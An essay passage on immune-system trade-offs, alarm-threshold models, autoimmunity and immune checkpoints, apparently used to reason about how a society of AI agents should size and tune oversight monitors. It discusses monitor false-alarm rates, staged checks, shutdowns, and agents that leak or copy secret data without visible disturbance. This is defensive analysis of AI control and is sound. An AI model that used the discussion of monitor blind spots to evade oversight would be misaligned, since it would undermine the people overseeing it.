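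All these animals gave something up when they used their defences. In *Trade-off between parasitoid resistance and larval competitive ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (1997), Alex Kraaijeveld and Charles Godfray tested whether an animal also loses anything by having a strong defence it isn't using. They exposed fruit fly larvae to a parasitic wasp that lays its eggs inside them, and bred from the larvae that killed the eggs. Within five generations, the proportion that survived an attack rose from about 5% to about 60%. They then raised larvae from the selected lines alongside competitors of another strain, with no wasps present. When food was short, the selected larvae were less likely to survive than larvae from unselected lines. Later work by the same group found that the selected larvae had about twice as many blood cells and fed more slowly.

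The fly results suggest why natural selection does not make every animal as resistant as it could be. Resistance rose twelvefold in five generations, so the genes for it were already in the population. They had presumably stayed rare because they put flies at a disadvantage in crowded conditions.

In *Fitness correlates of heritable variation in antibody responsiveness in a wild mammal*, Graham and colleagues (2010) studied Soay sheep, which live unmanaged on the Scottish islands of St Kilda and die in large numbers in some winters. They tested the sheep's blood for antibodies that bind the animal's own tissue. Sheep with strong antibody responses in general tended to have these antibodies. Females with them were more likely to survive harsh winters, but adults of both sexes with them produced fewer offspring. No single level of responsiveness was best in every year, which may be why the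 population keeps a mixture of strong and weak responders. The study is observational, so another inherited difference between the sheep could explain both results.

### Why the price is often invisible

Many studies find that defence uses few or no extra resources. Parker, Sadhir and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of influenza vaccination on resting metabolic rate and c-reactive protein concentrations*, gave 17 young adults a flu vaccine. Two days later, a blood marker of inflammation had about doubled, but resting energy use had not changed significantly either then or a week after the vaccine. The participants had all had flu vaccines before, so they may have responded mostly from immune memory. The study was also too small to rule out a modest effect, and average resting energy use on the seventh day was nearly 6% above the starting value.

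Nilsson, Granbom and Råberg found that energy use rose by only 5% in great tits given the plant protein used on the house sparrows. A higher dose produced a stronger immune response but no higher energy use. They concluded that energy cannot explain why animals trade immunity against reproduction or growth. If they are right, the explanation must be something else, such as scarce nutrients or damage to the body.

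Animals may also shift energy to defence from other functions, within a fixed total. For example, *Immunocompetence as a Component of Energy Budgets* also reports that a mild immune challenge went with smaller testes in the white-footed mice. In the men with respiratory infections, energy use rose 8% and, as Parker and colleagues point out, testosterone fell 10%. Measurements of whole-body energy use miss any energy that defence takes from other functions.

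Differences in food also complicate comparisons between wild animals, because the best-fed individuals can put more into both growth and defence. *Costs and constraints of cellular immune activity during development* tracked immune activity in juvenile blue monkeys by measuring a chemical in their urine. From month to month, monkeys with more immune activity grew no less than the others, and higher immune activity was linked to slower growth only over shorter intervals. Monkeys in better physical condition had more immune activity, so differences in food could have hidden a trade-off that each monkey still faced.

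Animals short of food may cut back their immune defences before they show any other sign of the shortage. *Food restriction compromises immune memory in deer mice* reports that mice fed 70% of their normal rations for two weeks had fewer antibody-producing cells in the spleen but weighed no less. The mice would have looked healthy until they were exposed again to an infection they had fought before.

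These results bear on how to estimate the resources oversight takes. A monitor that runs on idle computers displaces no work, just as the fed bees seemed to lose nothing by their immunity, but the same monitor displaces useful work when every computer is busy. A society that set its oversight share in quiet times would therefore underestimate how much work oversight displaces in busy ones, and a society that cut oversight under pressure might see no harm for some time.

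### Whether size changes the share

A civilization of AI agents could be very large, so it matters whether larger animals devote a larger share of their resources to defence. Biologists use an exponent to describe how a trait changes with body size. If the concentration of immune cells in blood is proportional to *M*ᵇ, where *M* is body mass, then *b* = 0 means a mouse and an elephant have the same number of cells per litre, and a positive *b* means the elephant has more.

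*The Effects of Body Mass on Immune Cell Concentrations of Mammals* (Downs, Dochtermann and colleagues, 2020) estimated *b* from the blood of healthy zoo animals of 259 species. Two theories predict *b* = 0 for lymphocytes, one because it assumes that every animal needs the same level of protection. A third predicts −0.25 for white blood cells generally, because large animals' slower metabolism per gram should slow cell production. The estimates were −0.04 for lymphocytes, which is close to zero, and 0.11 for neutrophils, which none of the theories predicted.

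An exponent of 0.11 has a small effect unless animals differ enormously in size. An elephant weighs about 250,000 times as much as a mouse, and 250,000 to the power 0.11 is about 3.9, so the elephant's blood should have about four times as many neutrophils per litre. If blood volume is proportional to body mass, the elephant should have about a million times as many neutrophils in total. Downs and colleagues give 13.3 million times, which does not follow from their exponent. Their cell counts must also be wrong, because they report thousands of times more neutrophils in a 15-gram mouse than Sender and colleagues found in a man's entire body.

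Large animals may need extra neutrophils because they meet more microbes in total, and because their own cells multiply more slowly while the microbes do not. Downs, Schoenle and colleagues (2022), in *Large Mammals Have More Powerful Antibacterial Defenses Than Expected*, likewise found that large mammals defend themselves against bacteria better than their metabolic rates would suggest. (Large animals also have more cells that could become cancerous, which is a separate problem.)

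More cells do not necessarily mean a larger share of energy. An animal's total energy use grows with body mass roughly as *M*^(3/4), so the energy used by each cell falls as *M*^(−1/4) (Althaus 2015, *Of mice, macaques and men*). The total number of neutrophils in the blood grows as *M*^(1.11). If each neutrophil follows the same rule as other cells, their combined energy use grows as *M*^(0.86) and their share of the animal's total grows as *M*^(0.11), which would make that share about four times higher in an elephant than in a mouse.

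The result changes if most of the energy goes into making neutrophils. Dingli and Pacheco (2006), in *Allometric Scaling of the Active Hematopoietic Stem Cell Pool across Mammals*, predict that the number of active blood-producing stem cells grows with body mass as *M*^(3/4), in proportion to total energy use. If neutrophil production grows at the same rate, it takes the same share of energy at every size, and large animals have more neutrophils only because each one lasts longer. They based their prediction on young red blood cells, so it may not hold for neutrophils.

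Body size also explains little of the variation between species. In Downs and colleagues' data, body mass accounted for about 9% of the variation in neutrophil concentration and 3% in lymphocyte concentration, while shared ancestry accounted for 77% and 68%. When they added lifespan, diet, social life and reproduction to the analysis, the scaling exponent for neutrophils was no longer clearly different from zero.

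An animal's investment in defence may depend more on its exposure to disease than on the size of its group. *Promiscuity and the Primate Immune System* (Nunn, Gittleman and Antonovics, 2000) compared white blood cell counts in 41 primate species. The counts were higher in species whose females mate with more males, and so run a greater risk of sexually transmitted disease. Group size, population density, time spent on the ground and body mass did not predict the counts. If AI societies are similar, the right share of resources to spend on oversight would depend less on how many agents there are than on how often they take data or instructions from agents they have no reason to trust.

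## How suspicious a monitor should be

Any defence needs an alarm threshold, the strength of evidence that triggers a response. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms. Metcalf and Graham (2018), in *Schedule and magnitude of reproductive investment under immune trade-offs explains sex differences*, derive a formula for the best threshold in an animal. They use their model to ask why female birds and mammals often detect infections more readily than males, while males often respond more strongly.

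*Optimal immune specificity at the intersection of host life history* (Downie, Mayer and colleagues, 2021) applies the same model to 129 species. Its values make a convenient worked example, although they are illustrative and were not measured in any animal.

### Deriving the best threshold

In each time step, an animal is infected with probability *i*, and its immune system either responds or does not. There are four possible outcomes, three of which add a hazard, or risk of dying. Hazards add up, and an animal with a total hazard of *h* survives the time step with probability e^(−*h*). A total hazard of 0.3 kills about 26% of animals.

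| | Response | No response |
|---|---|---|
| Infected | true alarm: *R* = 0.01 | miss: *D* = 0.3 |
| Not infected | false alarm: *A* = 0.1 | no added hazard |

The assumption that a false alarm is ten times as dangerous as a response to a real infection is odd, because the same response should do at least as much damage in an infected body. The assumption is more plausible for AI agents, because shutting down a harmless agent wastes whatever it was doing, whereas a harmful agent is usually doing little honest work.

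The next ingredient is the trade-off between sensitivity and false alarms. If *f* is the false-alarm rate (one minus the specificity), then

sensitivity = 1 − e^(−γ*f*)

where γ is discrimination. With γ = 4, a false-alarm rate of 10% goes with a sensitivity of 33%, a rate of 20% with 55%, and a rate of 50% with 86%. Each further rise in false alarms therefore catches fewer extra infections. With γ = 20, a false-alarm rate of 10% is enough for a sensitivity of 86%.

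Multiplying each hazard by the probability of its outcome gives the chance of surviving one time step:

survival = exp(−[*B* + (1 − *i*)*Af* + *iD*e^(−γ*f*) + *iR*(1 − e^(−γ*f*))])

*B* is the background hazard from everything other than infection and immunity. The second term is the hazard from false alarms, the third from misses, and the last from responses to real infections.

The best threshold makes the sum in square brackets as small as possible. Suppose the threshold falls slightly, so that *f* rises a little. The hazard from false alarms then grows at the rate (1 − *i*)*A*. The immune system also detects more infections, and each detection replaces the hazard *D* with the much smaller *R*. At the best threshold, the extra harm equals the extra benefit:

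(1 − *i*)*A* = γ*i*(*D* − *R*)e^(−γ*f*)

Since e^(−γ*f*) is the fraction of infections that the immune system misses, the best miss rate is

(1 − *i*)*A* / [γ*i*(*D* − *R*)]

Solving for the specificity gives Metcalf and Graham's formula:

best specificity = 1 + (1/γ) × [ln(*A*/(*D* − *R*)) + ln((1 − *i*)/i) + ln(1/γ)]

The first logarithm compares the harm of a false alarm with the harm that a correct response prevents. The second contains the odds against infection. If either ratio rises, the best specificity rises, so the animal should respond less readily. The terms with γ adjust for the quality of the detector. *B* no longer appears in the formula, so dangers unrelated to infection do not change the best threshold. If the formula gives a specificity above 1, the animal should never respond, and if it gives one below 0, the animal should always respond.

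### Common and rare threats

With the values from Downie and colleagues and γ = 4, the best threshold changes greatly with the probability of infection.

| Probability of infection | Best sensitivity | Best specificity | False alarms as a share of responses | Added hazard at the best threshold | Added hazard with no response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 94% | 29% | 34% | 0.045 | 0.180 |
| 0.2 | 66% | 73% | 62% | 0.043 | 0.060 |
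| 0.1 | 22% | 94% | 72% | 0.029 | 0.030 |
| 0.05 | 0% | 100% | none | 0.015 | 0.015 |

When infection is common, the best policy is to respond to nearly every infection and to most healthy states as well. When the probability of infection is 0.1, even the best threshold reduces the added hazard by less than 3%. Below about 0.08, the best policy is never to respond.

Responding is worthwhile when the probability of infection, given the evidence, is above *A*/(*A* + *D* − *R*), which is about 26% here. In this model, the strongest possible evidence multiplies the odds of infection by γ = 4. If 5% of animals are infected, that evidence raises the odds from 1 to 19 to 4 to 19, a probability of 17%, which is still too low to justify a response.

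In practice, a weak detector should not act on ambiguous signs of a rare threat. "Never respond" is too strong a rule, because real detectors sometimes find nearly conclusive evidence.

Raising more alarms with the same detector would make matters worse. At a 5% infection rate, an animal with γ = 4 could catch 55% of infections by accepting false alarms in 20% of healthy states, but its added hazard would rise from 0.015 to 0.026. With γ = 20, the best threshold would catch 67% of infections with false alarms in under 6% of healthy states, and the added hazard would fall to about 0.011. When threats are rare, a society should therefore improve discrimination before it raises more alarms.

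Better discrimination uses resources, however. *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* gives the example of a jellyfish that senses predators through ambiguous touches. Natural selection can improve its discrimination by adding sensory receptors and nerve circuits, but these use energy. Metcalf and Graham's formula does not count the resources used for discrimination, so using it to size an oversight share requires adding what better detectors need.

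The monitor in the earlier example, which caught 90% of harmful tasks with a false-alarm rate of 1%, has a γ of about 230. When only one task in 1,000 is harmful, even its strongest evidence raises the probability of harm to just 19%. With the hazards used above, acting on its flags would do more harm than good. If each detection prevented 100 times as much loss as a false alarm caused, it would ideally catch about 96% of harmful tasks, with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. The same monitor can therefore be too suspicious for minor misconduct and not suspicious enough for serious misconduct.

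### How strong the response should be

The best threshold also depends on what happens after an alarm. If false alarms did half as much damage (*A* = 0.05), the best sensitivity at an infection probability of 0.2 would rise from 66% to 83%. A society with a gentler way to check or restrain its agents can therefore be more suspicious of them.

Metcalf and Graham extend the model by letting the strength of the response vary. A stronger response controls infections better, which lowers *D*, but damages the body more, which raises *A*. They assume *A* = e^(−0.8*D*) and that responding to a real infection adds 1% of *A*. The table gives the chance of surviving one time step at four combinations, using their formula with half of all animals infected and γ = 4.

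| | Mild response (*D* = 4, *A* = 0.04) | Strong response (*D* = 0.1, *A* = 0.92) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive detection (95%) | 88% | 69% |
| Insensitive detection (5%) | 15% | 93% |

An animal's survival peaks at two combinations of detection and response. It can detect infections sensitively and respond mildly, so that false alarms are frequent but do little damage, or detect them less sensitively and respond strongly, so that false alarms are damaging but rare. Other combinations do badly because the animal either damages itself repeatedly or leaves dangerous infections alone.

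The second peak depends on the doubtful assumption that a stronger immune response makes the infections it misses less dangerous. In the formula, and in the code that Metcalf and Graham published, *D* is the hazard from those infections, and it is unclear how a stronger response could reduce it. If *D* stayed at 4, survival with insensitive detection and a strong response would be about 15% instead of 93%. The assumption makes more sense if the immune system eventually notices and clears an infection that it missed at first.

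Both combinations of sensitivity and response strength are possible designs for an AI monitor, though Metcalf and Graham do not discuss AI. A sensitive monitor with mild responses would flag many agents and slow them down, ask them to confirm an action, or pass their work to a better monitor. An insensitive monitor with strong responses would wait for clear evidence, then shut the agent down, cancel its permissions and search for copies of it. Waiting is reasonable only if the harm becomes visible later and the society can still repair it. Waiting would be a poor policy against an agent that leaks secrets, since no later response can make them secret again.

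### Risk that changes over a lifetime

The formula gives the best threshold for one stage of life, but the risk of infection often changes with age. Downie and colleagues gave each model animal a sensitivity that stayed fixed for life and looked for the value that made its population grow fastest. In one scenario, the probability of infection fell from 0.6 to 0.2 at maturity, and in another it rose from 0.2 to 0.6.

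When risk fell at maturity, animals whose reproduction increased with age did best with a more specific immune system than animals whose reproduction declined with age. When risk rose at maturity, the order reversed. The best compromise depends most on the stages of life that contribute most to population growth, so an animal that has most of its offspring early should have a threshold that suits the risks of early life.

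Downie and colleagues then ran the model with published survival and reproduction records from the 129 species. The model again predicted opposite effects depending on how risk changed, with a higher reproductive rate going with lower specificity when risk fell at maturity and higher specificity when it rose. The effect was modest, at about 0.04 in specificity for a typical difference in reproductive rate between species. Age at first reproduction had a clear effect when risk changed in one step at maturity, but not when it changed smoothly over life. These are predictions, since nobody has measured the best specificity in each species.

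The reversal happens because an animal has to use the same threshold all its life. A society of AI agents could avoid this by using a different threshold for each stage of an agent's service. With the values above, it would aim for 94% sensitivity in the riskier stage and 66% in the safer one. It would still need to know which stage was riskier, which is unclear because new agents have no record of good behaviour, but older ones have had longer to pick up malicious instructions.

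### The smoke detector principle

In *The smoke detector principle*, the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse (2018) uses a simpler rule to explain why the body so often overreacts. He says frequent false alarms are normal when responding does little harm, missing a real threat could be disastrous and the evidence is uncertain. People put up with smoke alarms that react to burnt toast for the same reason.

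If a response gives complete protection, it is worth making whenever

probability of danger > cost of responding / cost of the harm

Suppose an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and a lion attack would do as much harm as losing 10,000. The animal should run if the probability of a lion is above 1%. When a noise is just loud enough to justify running, 99% of escapes are false alarms. Louder noises are more likely to come from a lion, so the proportion of false alarms among all escapes is lower than the 99% Nesse concludes.

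Nesse's *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* gives a fuller calculation. It assumes that harmless and dangerous cues follow two overlapping bell curves, with averages two standard deviations apart, and that 10% of cues are dangerous. Missing a danger is 1,000 times as harmful as responding. The best threshold catches 99.96% of dangers but also triggers a response to 91% of harmless cues, so about 89% of all responses are false alarms.

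If the averages are four standard deviations apart, false alarms fall to 65% of responses. By the same calculation, the share of harmless cues that trigger a false alarm falls from 91% to about 21%. This contradicts Nesse, who writes that better discrimination helps "only a little" and leaves the false-alarm rate for harmless cues unchanged. Better discrimination is therefore valuable even when misses are so dangerous that a high false-alarm rate is justified.

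Real fire alarms also produce many false alarms. *Identifying Characteristic Fire Properties with Stationary and Non-Stationary Fire Alarm Systems* cites Polish statistics for 2021, in which automatic systems accounted for 42.7% of false alarms but only 1.3% of real ones. The systems may still be worthwhile, because many fires start in places without one, and an early warning in a crowded building may justify many unnecessary trips by the fire brigade.

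For AI agents, the rule implies a separate threshold for each kind of response. Suppose a harmful task would destroy 1,000 units of resources. A closer inspection that uses 1 unit, and reliably stops the task if it is harmful, is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 0.1%. A shutdown that wastes 100 units is worthwhile only if the probability is above 10%. In staged monitoring, the first check should therefore flag tasks at a much lower probability of harm than the last.

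### When the principle fails

The rule for responding assumes that a response prevents all of the harm. If it prevents only part of the harm, the formula should include only that part, which raises the threshold. For example, a shutdown that takes effect after an agent has sent stolen data prevents little harm, even if the theft is disastrous.

A response can also seem minor each time but be a large burden in total. Nesse gives the example of American towns that ban parking beside fire hydrants, although firefighters have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of needing a particular hydrant on a given day. Nesse suggests the towns might be safer if they charged for parking there and gave the money to the fire department. A small delay on every task that agents perform could likewise do more harm in total than it prevents.

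Some responses become dangerous when they are too strong. Fever helps fight infection, but a very high fever can cause seizures. Nesse argues that when overshooting is worse than undershooting, the best response under uncertainty is weaker than the one that would be best on average. For this reason, an AI monitor that can shut down a power grid should be more cautious about acting than one that can only request a second check.

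Thresholds that adjust to experience can keep falling until they are too low. After a panic attack, people often react as if they had met a real danger and become more prone to further attacks. Nesse and Schulkin describe a similar weakness in pain, where repeated tissue damage lowers the threshold and leaves people vulnerable to chronic pain. An AI monitor could develop the same fault if it treated its own flags as proof of harm. Each false alarm would raise its estimate of the base rate of harm, and the higher estimate would produce more false alarms. Investigators can prevent this by updating the estimate only with cases they have confirmed.

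New conditions can also make an old threshold harmful. When a failing heart moves too little blood, the kidneys respond as if the body were dehydrated and retain fluid, which makes the heart failure worse. This response evolved in conditions where low blood pressure was a good sign of dehydration. Monitors trained on one generation of AI agents may similarly misjudge the next.

When decisions are repeated, greater danger can raise the best threshold for reacting instead of lowering it. The standard theory predicts that animals should flee more readily where predators are more common. *The erroneous signals of detection theory* (Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2017) models an animal that uses one unit of energy in every time step and gains two when it forages. It dies if its energy runs out or if it forages while a predator is present, and it must store ten units to reproduce. In this model,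 the animal should flee less readily as predators become more common, because each escape uses energy that it must replace by foraging under the same danger.

This reversal happens only if the danger persists and escaping drains the animal's reserves. If the danger will soon pass, fleeing readily is still best. If fleeing leaves reserves unchanged, the standard prediction holds. Trimmer and colleagues also find that an animal with a constant risk of dying from other causes should become warier as predators go from rare to fairly common, then bolder as they become very common.

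Stopping one agent would hardly affect the reserves of a large AI society, so the standard prediction probably holds for most monitoring. The reversal is more likely for a service that most agents depend on, because a society under constant threat could not keep halting it at every weak sign of trouble.

The threshold can also change how common the threat is. *The Evolution of Immune Sensitivity under Immunopathological and Autoimmune Costs* (Aldakak, Rühli and colleagues, 2020) models parasites that spread between hosts. If most hosts detect infections readily, they recover sooner and infect fewer others, so each host gains less from being sensitive.

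This feedback can overturn the simple model's prediction that a deadlier infection always warrants greater sensitivity. The prediction still holds when the immune system damages the body only during infections. But if sensitivity causes autoimmunity throughout life, deadlier parasites can favour lower sensitivity. They kill their hosts sooner and spread less, so infections become rarer while the autoimmune damage continues. The same reasoning would apply to AI agents only if the most harmful behaviour stopped itself from spreading, for instance by quickly crashing the agents it took over.

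In this model, evolution also leads to a poor result for the population. Aldakak and colleagues find that it settles on the sensitivity that maximises the number of infected hosts, because hosts that can sustain more parasites displace the others. A society setting its own threshold would want to minimise its total losses instead, so it should not assume that the sensitivity of an evolved immune system is a good target.

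## Autoimmunity and the machinery that restrains attack

The threshold formula needs a figure for the harm done by a false alarm, which the examples so far have assumed. Medical records give a rough idea of the real harm, because in an autoimmune disease the body keeps acting on the same false alarm, often for life.

Conrad, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Incidence, prevalence, and co-occurrence of autoimmune disorders over time*, searched the health records of 22 million people in the UK for 19 of the most common autoimmune diseases, including rheumatoid arthritis, multiple sclerosis and psoriasis. These diseases affected 10.2% of the population between 2000 and 2019 (13.1% of women and 7.4% of men). The rate of first diagnoses rose by only 4% over the period, but because most of these diseases are incurable, cases accumulated, and the share of people living with one rose from 7.7% to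 11.0%.

The figure depends heavily on what counts as a case. Abend, He and colleagues (2024), in *Estimation of prevalence of autoimmune diseases in the United States*, looked for 105 diseases but found that only 4.6% of Americans had at least one. They counted a patient only if doctors had recorded the disease at least twice, 30 or more days apart, because American doctors often enter a provisional diagnosis to justify a test. For six diseases they checked, accepting a single record would have raised the number of cases by 31–53%. An increase of that size would close only part of the gap with the UK.

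The harm also depends on what the immune system attacks. In type 1 diabetes, it destroys the insulin-producing cells of the pancreas, which weigh about a gram in total. Livingstone and colleagues (2015) estimated from Scottish records that 20-year-olds with the disease could expect to live 11 to 13 years less than those without it. Shutting down one small AI agent by mistake could likewise do great damage if many other agents relied on it.

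At a prevalence of 10%, autoimmune disease would reduce a population's total working capacity by only about 1% if affected people lost a tenth of theirs on average. Autoimmune disease is only part of the damage that immune systems do. *Immune Evasion, Immunopathology and the Regulation of the Immune System* lists collateral damage during real infections among the main causes of the worst symptoms of tuberculosis, malaria and severe influenza.

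### Why natural selection has not removed it

Genes that raise the risk of autoimmune disease may persist because they also protect against infection. Women get autoimmune disease more often than men and generally respond more strongly to infections and vaccines, which fits this explanation, although hormones and the second X chromosome probably also contribute to the difference in autoimmunity. Ancient DNA offers a more direct test because it shows which gene variants became more common when infections killed many more people than they do now.

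Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East during the past 18,000 years. They looked for variants whose frequency changed more steadily than migration and chance could explain, and found 479. One is the main genetic risk factor for coeliac disease, in which gluten triggers an immune attack on the gut. People with two copies are 19 times as likely to develop the disease, yet the variant's frequency rose from almost zero to about 20% in 4,000 years. The variant lies in a gene that helps T cells recognise microbes, so the researchers suspect that it protected people against some infection. They do not know which one, and selection could have acted on a neighbouring gene instead.

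The pattern is less clear for other variants. One variant, a major risk factor for multiple sclerosis, rose in frequency from almost zero to 16% between 6,000 and 2,000 years ago, but has since become less common. Akbari and colleagues found no sign of selection on two variants linked to hypothyroidism and Crohn's disease, though earlier researchers had thought selection favoured them.

*Ancient DNA reveals that natural selection has upregulated the immune system* (Maravall-López, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across the whole genome, variants favoured by selection tend to reduce the risk of pneumonia, influenza, tuberculosis and gut infections in people today, but raise the risk of ulcerative colitis (a chronic inflammation of the bowel) and autoimmune hypothyroidism. This supports a trade-off between resisting infection and avoiding autoimmunity, but the average genetic correlation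 between selection and infection risk was only −0.04. The favoured variants also reduce the risk of asthma, which a simple trade-off would not predict. The part of selection linked to protection against gut infections predicts less ulcerative colitis, so the extra colitis risk must come from other genetic changes.

Researchers also disagree about individual genes. A variant of the gene *TYK2* weakens some of the signals between immune cells and lowers the risk of several autoimmune diseases. It became more common until about 3,000 years ago and then declined, supposedly because tuberculosis killed people with two copies. Cardona (2026) questions this explanation in *Rethinking TYK2 P1104A*. A study of 116,732 British volunteers included 249 people with two copies, who were no more likely than the others to go to hospital with infections. This is weak evidence about tuberculosis because few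 of the volunteers would have encountered it. Cardona also points out that drugs blocking one of the weakened signals cause little or no increase in tuberculosis. However, patients take those drugs as adults and for a limited time, whereas the variant acts from birth.

The best-known example comes from the Black Death. In 2022, Jennifer Klunk and colleagues compared DNA from 206 people who died in London and Denmark before, during or after the plague. They reported that a variant near the gene *ERAP2* had become much more common afterwards. The same variant raises the risk of Crohn's disease, so the plague seemed to have left Europeans more prone to immune disorders.

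Barton, Santander and colleagues (2023), in *Insufficient evidence for natural selection associated with the Black Death*, found an error in how Klunk's team had estimated each variant's frequency. After they corrected it, none of the four variants the team had highlighted passed the team's own tests. They also shuffled the "before" and "after" labels at random, and 7% of the shuffled datasets showed a stronger excess of change in immune genes than the original study reported. In England, the *ERAP2* variant is about as common today (44%) as it was between 1,000 and 2,000 years ago (47%).

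In *Reply to Barton et al*, Vilgalys, Klunk and colleagues (2023) used the corrected method and still found *ERAP2* to be the strongest candidate. They suggest that the variant helped people during the plague but did harm at other times, which would explain why its frequency hardly changed in the long run. The anthropologist John Hawks, in *another look at selection and the black death*, thinks short bursts of selection like this are likely for many immune genes, but wants larger samples. In the laboratory, immune cells from people with the variant controlled plague bacteria better, so the variant could have saved lives. Only DNA from the period can show whether it did, and 206 people are too few to settle the matter. Vilgalys and colleagues concede that they may have overestimated the effect.

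The ancient DNA supports a loose link between protection and autoimmunity, with many exceptions. It also shows that the best balance changes as threats change, since selection favoured some variants for thousands of years and then acted against them.

### How the body restrains its T cells

The thymus kills many developing T cells whose receptors bind strongly to the body's own molecules. To do this it needs samples of molecules that other organs make, and a gene called *AIRE* makes thymus cells produce thousands of them, including insulin. People without a working copy of *AIRE* usually develop autoimmune attacks on several glands in childhood.

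Many self-reactive cells escape this test. In *Clonal deletion prunes but does not eliminate self-specific αβ CD8+ T lymphocytes*, Yu and colleagues (2015) counted T cells that recognise a protein found only in males. The thymus should delete these cells in men but not in women, yet men still had about a third as many as women.

A T cell that has left the thymus needs two signals before its first attack. The first is a match between its receptor and a protein fragment on another cell, called the presenting cell. The second usually comes from B7, a group of proteins that presenting cells display in large amounts after they detect microbes or damage. The two signals therefore depend on different evidence. In 1987, Marc Jenkins and Ronald Schwartz used chemically treated presenting cells to give T cells the first signal without the second. The T cells did not multiply, and afterwards they failed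 to respond even to normal presenting cells.

A drug trial in London in 2006 showed the danger of bypassing this requirement. The drug, TGN1412, activated T cells through the receptor for the second signal, whether or not they had recognised anything. All six healthy volunteers who received it became critically ill within hours as their immune systems released large amounts of inflammatory chemicals, though all survived. Monkeys given the drug in earlier tests had not reacted this way.

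Some self-reactive T cells still become active, and regulatory T cells suppress them by direct contact or by releasing calming chemicals. Shimon Sakaguchi shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for discovering these cells. Other researchers had found that removing the thymus from mice three days after birth caused autoimmune disease, which was surprising because the thymus produces the cells that attack. Sakaguchi prevented the disease by injecting T cells from healthy mice, so some T cells had to be protective. In 1995, his team identified them by a surface protein called CD25. Mice that had no T cells of their own developed autoimmune disease in several organs when given only the T cells without CD25, but stayed healthy when they also received the cells with CD25.

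Mary Brunkow and Fred Ramsdell, who shared the prize, studied a strain of mice called scurfy, whose males have scaly skin and die within weeks as their T cells attack their organs. They narrowed the cause to a region of the X chromosome with 20 possible genes, and found the mutation in the last one they examined. They named the gene *Foxp3* and reported it in 2001. Mutations in the human version, *FOXP3*, cause IPEX, a disease in which baby boys develop severe diarrhoea, eczema and often type 1 diabetes. Many die young without a transplant of blood-forming stem cells. In 2003, Sakaguchi's team and others showed that *Foxp3* controls the development of regulatory T cells.

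Mice need regulatory T cells throughout life. *Immune Evasion, Immunopathology and the Regulation of the Immune System* cites experiments in which destroying these cells caused catastrophic autoimmunity in both young and adult mice. Healthy animals therefore carry many T cells that would attack the body's own tissues if nothing restrained them.

Restraint also increases during a successful response. After activation, T cells display CTLA-4, a protein that competes for B7, cutting off the second signal. They also display PD-1, which weakens their attack when it binds a matching protein on the surrounding tissue. Mice without CTLA-4 die at three to four weeks old, while mice without PD-1 develop milder autoimmune disease later in life. Once the infection is gone, the signals that kept the T cells alive fade, and more than 90% of the cells that multiplied die within weeks. The survivors include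 the memory cells.

### Recognition and disturbance

The second signal for T cells depends partly on innate immunity, which has a similar problem. Its receptors recognise molecules that harmless gut bacteria share with dangerous ones, so detecting those molecules is not enough to justify an attack. In *Biological and clinical implications of a model of surveillance immunity*, Willmann and Moita (2025) propose that the body combines two kinds of information. Innate receptors show that a microbe is present, and disruptions to normal body functions, such as damaged membranes or failing protein production, show how dangerous it is.

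The inflammasome, a group of proteins inside cells that triggers inflammation, typically needs two signals. Detecting a microbe makes the cell produce the components. A second event then activates them, often potassium leaking out of the cell through holes that bacterial toxins have made in its membrane. A harmless bacterium normally provides only the first signal.

Willmann and Moita also describe a graded version of this idea, in which the response becomes stronger as the evidence of danger grows. The response is stronger to live microbes than to dead ones, and stronger when microbes produce toxins or invade tissue that should be sterile. A society of AI agents could similarly increase its restrictions on an agent as signs of real damage accumulate.

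Their model is still a hypothesis, and it does not require both signals in every case. They think a severe disturbance alone can start a response, and they note that the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* defends itself against pathogens without standard innate receptors. The immune response also causes disturbance, which could strengthen the response further. A monitoring system that counted disruption as evidence of harm would have the same weakness if it failed to exclude the disruption caused by its own shutdowns.

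Waiting for a disturbance also gives the threat time to act, and some harm causes no disturbance. For example, an AI agent could copy secret data while everything around it kept working normally.

### What happens when doctors loosen the restraints

Pathogens and tumours both exploit the body's restraints on its immune system. *Immune Evasion, Immunopathology and the Regulation of the Immune System* lists several pathogens that activate regulatory T cells, including the parasite *Leishmania major* and the herpes simplex virus. Others make the host produce a chemical that calms the immune response, or produce a version of it themselves. Suppression by parasites can also protect the host from its own immune system. Infection with the blood fluke *Schistosoma mansoni* prevented type 1 diabetes in mice prone to it. Doctors hoped to use parasites as treatments, but Schölmerich and colleagues reported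 in 2017 that pig whipworm eggs worked no better than a placebo in a trial for Crohn's disease.

Many tumours display the protein that activates PD-1, which weakens the T cells that could attack them. Checkpoint inhibitors are drugs that block PD-1, CTLA-4 or similar restraints. Trials of these drugs are the closest thing to a controlled experiment on how much protection and damage result from loosening immune restraints in people.

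Larkin and colleagues (2015), in *Combined Nivolumab and Ipilimumab or Monotherapy in Untreated Melanoma*, randomly assigned 945 patients with advanced skin cancer to three groups. One received ipilimumab, which blocks CTLA-4; another received nivolumab, which blocks PD-1; and the third received both. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was receiving what. The last column of the table comes from a follow-up of the same trial, published in 2024.

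| Treatment | Tumours shrank substantially or disappeared | Severe side effects of treatment | Alive after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipilimumab | 19% | 27% | 19% |
| Nivolumab | 44% | 16% | 37% |
| Both | 58% | 55% | 43% |

The side-effects column includes every severe reaction that doctors attributed to the drugs. Many were immune attacks on healthy tissue, especially the bowel and the liver.

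Adding ipilimumab to nivolumab produced tumour responses in about 14 more of every 100 patients and severe side effects in about 39 more. After ten years, 6 more of every 100 were alive, although the trial was not large enough to compare these two groups reliably. Many patients would accept that trade because advanced melanoma is usually fatal without effective treatment, but it would be a very bad one for a healthy person. The best amount of restraint depends on how likely and how serious the threat is, as the threshold formula also implies.

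Which restraint the doctors loosen also matters. Blocking CTLA-4 alone helped fewer patients and harmed more than blocking PD-1 alone. In mice, too, losing CTLA-4 was much more dangerous than losing PD-1. CTLA-4 acts mainly when T cells first become active, so blocking it releases many cells that have nothing to do with the tumour. PD-1 acts mainly in the tissue under attack. In an emergency, a society of agents might likewise do better to relax the limits on monitors close to the trouble than on all its monitors.

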